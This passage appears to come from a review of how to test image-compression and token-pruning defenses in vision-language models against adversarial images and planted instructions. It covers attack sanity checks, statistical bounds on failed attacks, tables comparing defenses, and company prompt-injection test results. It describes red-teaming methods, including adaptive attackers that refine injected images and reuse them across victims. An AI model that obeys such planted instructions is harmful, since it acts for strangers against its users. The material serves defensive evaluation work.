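| More steps don't weaken the attack | The gradient is misleading or the steps are too large |
| Doubling the steps no longer helps | The search stopped too early, so the defense looks too strong |
| A higher noise limit never lowers success | The search misses solutions that were already available |
| Unlimited changes always succeed | The researcher is applying the attack incorrectly |
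| An attacker with the weights does better than one without | The defense hides the gradient without removing the weakness |
| The attack works when random choices are fixed | Something other than randomness is stopping the attack |
| The attack works with the defense switched off | The attack is faulty, or another part of the system blocks it |

The check with unlimited changes needs adjusting for vision-language models. An attacker who wants wrong answers can replace the whole picture with plain gray, so accuracy should fall at least to the model's score without an image. An attack that plants an instruction should succeed at least as often as an image filled with the same words in large, clear type. For a harmful request, the best reference is the same attack on the undefended model.

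Comparing attacks with and without access to the model's weights is especially useful for token dropping, because the selection step can mislead a gradient search. Researchers should compare the results image by image. If a search that uses only the model's answers succeeds on some images where the gradient attack fails, the gradient attack needs work on those images. Gradient-free searches do poorly against randomized defenses. If both kinds of attack fail against a defense that picks tokens at random, the researcher should hold the random choices constant, get the attack working, and then restore the randomness.

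When Zhang, Ma and colleagues attacked GTM through a smooth approximation of its mask, the search made no progress. They could have kept the approximation and repeated the search with a mask that covered only one or two tokens. Failure would have suggested that the approximation was the problem, while success would have made the original result more convincing. Researchers can also test a new attack on a defense that others have already broken, such as JPEG compression.

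Testers should count an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40 of 100 images, and 15 images are fooled by both. Reporting the attacks separately suggests 60% robustness, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 65 images, so robustness is 35%.

Carlini and colleagues warn against judging a defense by whether it satisfies every item on their list, because a useless defense could do so and some of the strongest defenses they knew of did not.

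### Controls for compression

Comparing a selection rule with random dropping at the same token budget separates the benefit of the rule from the benefit of simply having fewer tokens. Attack results alone can't show why a compressed model resisted, even when the attack is strong. *Still There, No Longer Seen* reports token swaps in which random replacements repaired about two-fifths as many failures as carefully chosen ones, so a good part of the repair didn't depend on choosing tokens carefully.

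The test also needs the same attacked inputs uncompressed, with all tokens kept, the same questions without an image, and harmless requests in the same form as the harmful ones. These controls help separate the effect of compression from guessing, failure to see the image, and over-refusal.

Developers need to tune a defense on different data from the data they use to report results, as Gu and colleagues did for OOD-VTP. On the SafeBench examples used for tuning Qwen2.5-VL, the best setting raised the refusal rate by 17 percentage points, to 37%. On the remaining examples, the gain was 12.5 points. Trying many layers and pruning rates makes it likely that the best setting scored well partly by chance.

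Separating examples within one benchmark is only the first step, because no one can know in advance which benchmark the next attack on a deployed system will resemble. A stricter test would be to choose one layer and pruning rate using written requests, then apply them unchanged to noise and generated scenes. Gu and colleagues describe their search over settings as an estimate of the most protection the method could give.

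### Testing suggestive scenes

Manipulating a model through mood, color or flattering light doesn't require a gradient attack, since anyone can take or generate a suggestive picture. The main difficulty in testing is that pictures differ in many ways at once, so a test needs matched pairs that differ in one feature, such as the color of the shading, and are the same in everything the user's question depends on.

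The number of pairs determines how far the result generalizes. A thousand rounds with one pair measure that pair precisely but provide almost no evidence about other pictures. For example, a researcher might measure the color effect in 30 pairs, with and without compression. If compression did nothing, the effect would shrink in about 15 pairs by chance, and in 20 or more only about 5% of the time. Each pair also needs a few questions about its content, to check that the model can still see it.

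Testing random pairs isn't enough if the defense is claimed to work against attackers. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker would look for one deliberately. The test should therefore let an adversary generate many scenes, see how the compressed model responds, and submit the scenes that influence it most.

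Researchers then have to remeasure the chosen scenes with new runs. Suppose a model picks the adversary's target option half the time, and the adversary tries 100 scenes that have no effect. With 100 runs per scene, the model would still pick that option about 62% of the time in the best scene, by chance.

### How many failed attacks are enough

If an attack fails 200 times in a row, its true success rate may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which 200 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

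$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%$$

At that rate, an attacker who tries 50 times succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.0149)^{50} \approx 0.53$$

So a test with no successes at all can't rule out that an attacker with 50 tries has a better than even chance.

| Failed tries in the test | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of success in 50 tries at that rate |
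|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 2.5% |

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success, which is often untrue of real attacks. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against an agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 to operate a graphical interface. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 86% after ten. The observed rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. Apparently, the attack kept failing in some scenarios however often it was repeated, and succeeded quickly in others. Researchers should therefore report both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios with at least one success.

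More importantly, the bound applies only to the attack the researchers ran. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, makes this point about a case in which 6,000 attempts failed. According to the table, the success rate of such attempts is below 0.05%, but an attacker with a more sophisticated method could still succeed.

### How the published tests compare

The next table covers the main defenses in this debate. The second column gives what the attacker knew in the most demanding test.

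| Defense | Attacker's knowledge | Adaptive test | Main controls | Utility measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD-VTP | model and pruning rule | yes | all tokens, random pruning, pooling, separate tuning data | MME, OCRBench, GQA |
| GTM | model and mask | yes | all tokens, a different score | MM-Vet, HR-Bench-4K |
| DTR | model and defense | yes, 50 examples | harmless requests, removing high-weight tokens | MM-Vet, response time |
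| Q-MLLM | model | partly; the gradient stopped at the codebook | other models, neutral images | ScienceQA, POPE |
| SAP | neither the pruning method nor SAP | no | all tokens, random dropping, each step alone | four general benchmarks |
| Stability-aware selection | encoder | no | all tokens, no image | VQA-v2 |
| Random candidate pool | encoder | no | all tokens, no image | VQA-v2 |
| Removing top-ranked regions | model and compression settings | no | removing random regions | clean accuracy |
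| TCS | encoder and the four shifts | yes | all tokens | computing cost |
| Masking the colored table | no attacker | no | two masking rules | eight reading questions |
| PatchCleanser | everything, for patches up to a set size | replaced by a proof | several patch sizes and shapes | ImageNet accuracy |

OOD-VTP has the broadest set of controls among the uncertified defenses. Their success rates can't be fairly ranked because the tests used different attacks and goals. A fair ranking would require adapting every attack to every defense and counting a defense as having failed on an image if any attack worked.

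Someone other than a defense's designers should run that comparison. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Missing code is part of the reason. When Athalye's team broke the defenses from ICLR 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as testing their security.

### How AI companies test planted instructions

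Companies that sell AI agents face the same problem, because an agent that works from screenshots can encounter instructions planted by strangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes several tests of this kind and warns against relying on fixed sets of known attacks. Its tests of coding and graphical interfaces use Shade, a system built by the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks based on how the model responds.

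| Test | Source of the attacks | Tries | Success without added safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface | Shade | 14 scenarios × 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser | made against Opus 4.7, then reused | 110 scenarios × 10 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding | Shade | 40 scenarios × 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding | a stronger version of Shade | 40 scenarios × 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The first two rows are the relevant ones for images. In the graphical-interface test, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario. This is strong evidence about the 14 scenarios tested but much weaker evidence about others. If the 14 were a random sample, two broken scenarios would be compatible with up to about 39% of all such scenarios being breakable within 200 attempts.

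The browser test covers more situations, but its attacks were designed for an older model, so for Fable 5.1 it is closer to a static test. Its figures also combine instructions the model received in screenshots with those it received as page text. Anthropic doesn't report either test at different image resolutions or token budgets, so the results can't show whether compression helps.

The coding tests, which don't involve images, show how much the attack success rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, its success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 90.93%, compared with 2.68% for the earlier version.

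They also show why testers should attack the whole system. A safety classifier redirected many of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful coding attacks came through the older model. Under the stronger attack, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. A test of the new model alone would have missed the weakness. A company makes a similar mistake if it tests its model on full-size images but compresses images in its product.

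VentureBeat compared safety documents, mostly from spring 2026, and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Meta used a set of 97 agent tasks, and Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### Whether the standard is too strict

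Real attackers usually have less knowledge and fewer chances than this protocol allows. Anthropic calls its own threat model "deliberately permissive" because a real attacker typically doesn't know the target's exact setup, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Strict tests can also push developers toward defenses that make a product worse for ordinary users. Carlini and colleagues accept that if attacks are rare and mistakes do little harm, even a small loss of accuracy on clean inputs may not be worthwhile.

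The argument from detection is weaker than it looks. In *Repeat-After-Me*, the attacker refines an image on the same commercial model that the victim uses, so all the failed attempts can happen on the attacker's own account and the victim receives only the finished image. An attacker can also send one image to many people. At the 0.07% success rate from the graphical-interface test, a thousand independent attempts on different users would have about a 50% chance of at least one success.

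Developers can answer the rest of the objection by reporting results for several attackers, from one who has never heard of the defense to one who knows everything about it. Stopping uninformed attackers is useful, as long as nobody presents it as protection against fully informed ones. How much protection a company should require depends on how much damage a successful attack could do. An app that sorts holiday photographs could reasonably rely on a defense that stops only uninformed attackers. Willison advises against deploying any system in which a successful injection could cause irreversible harm, which would include an agent that can transfer money without asking.
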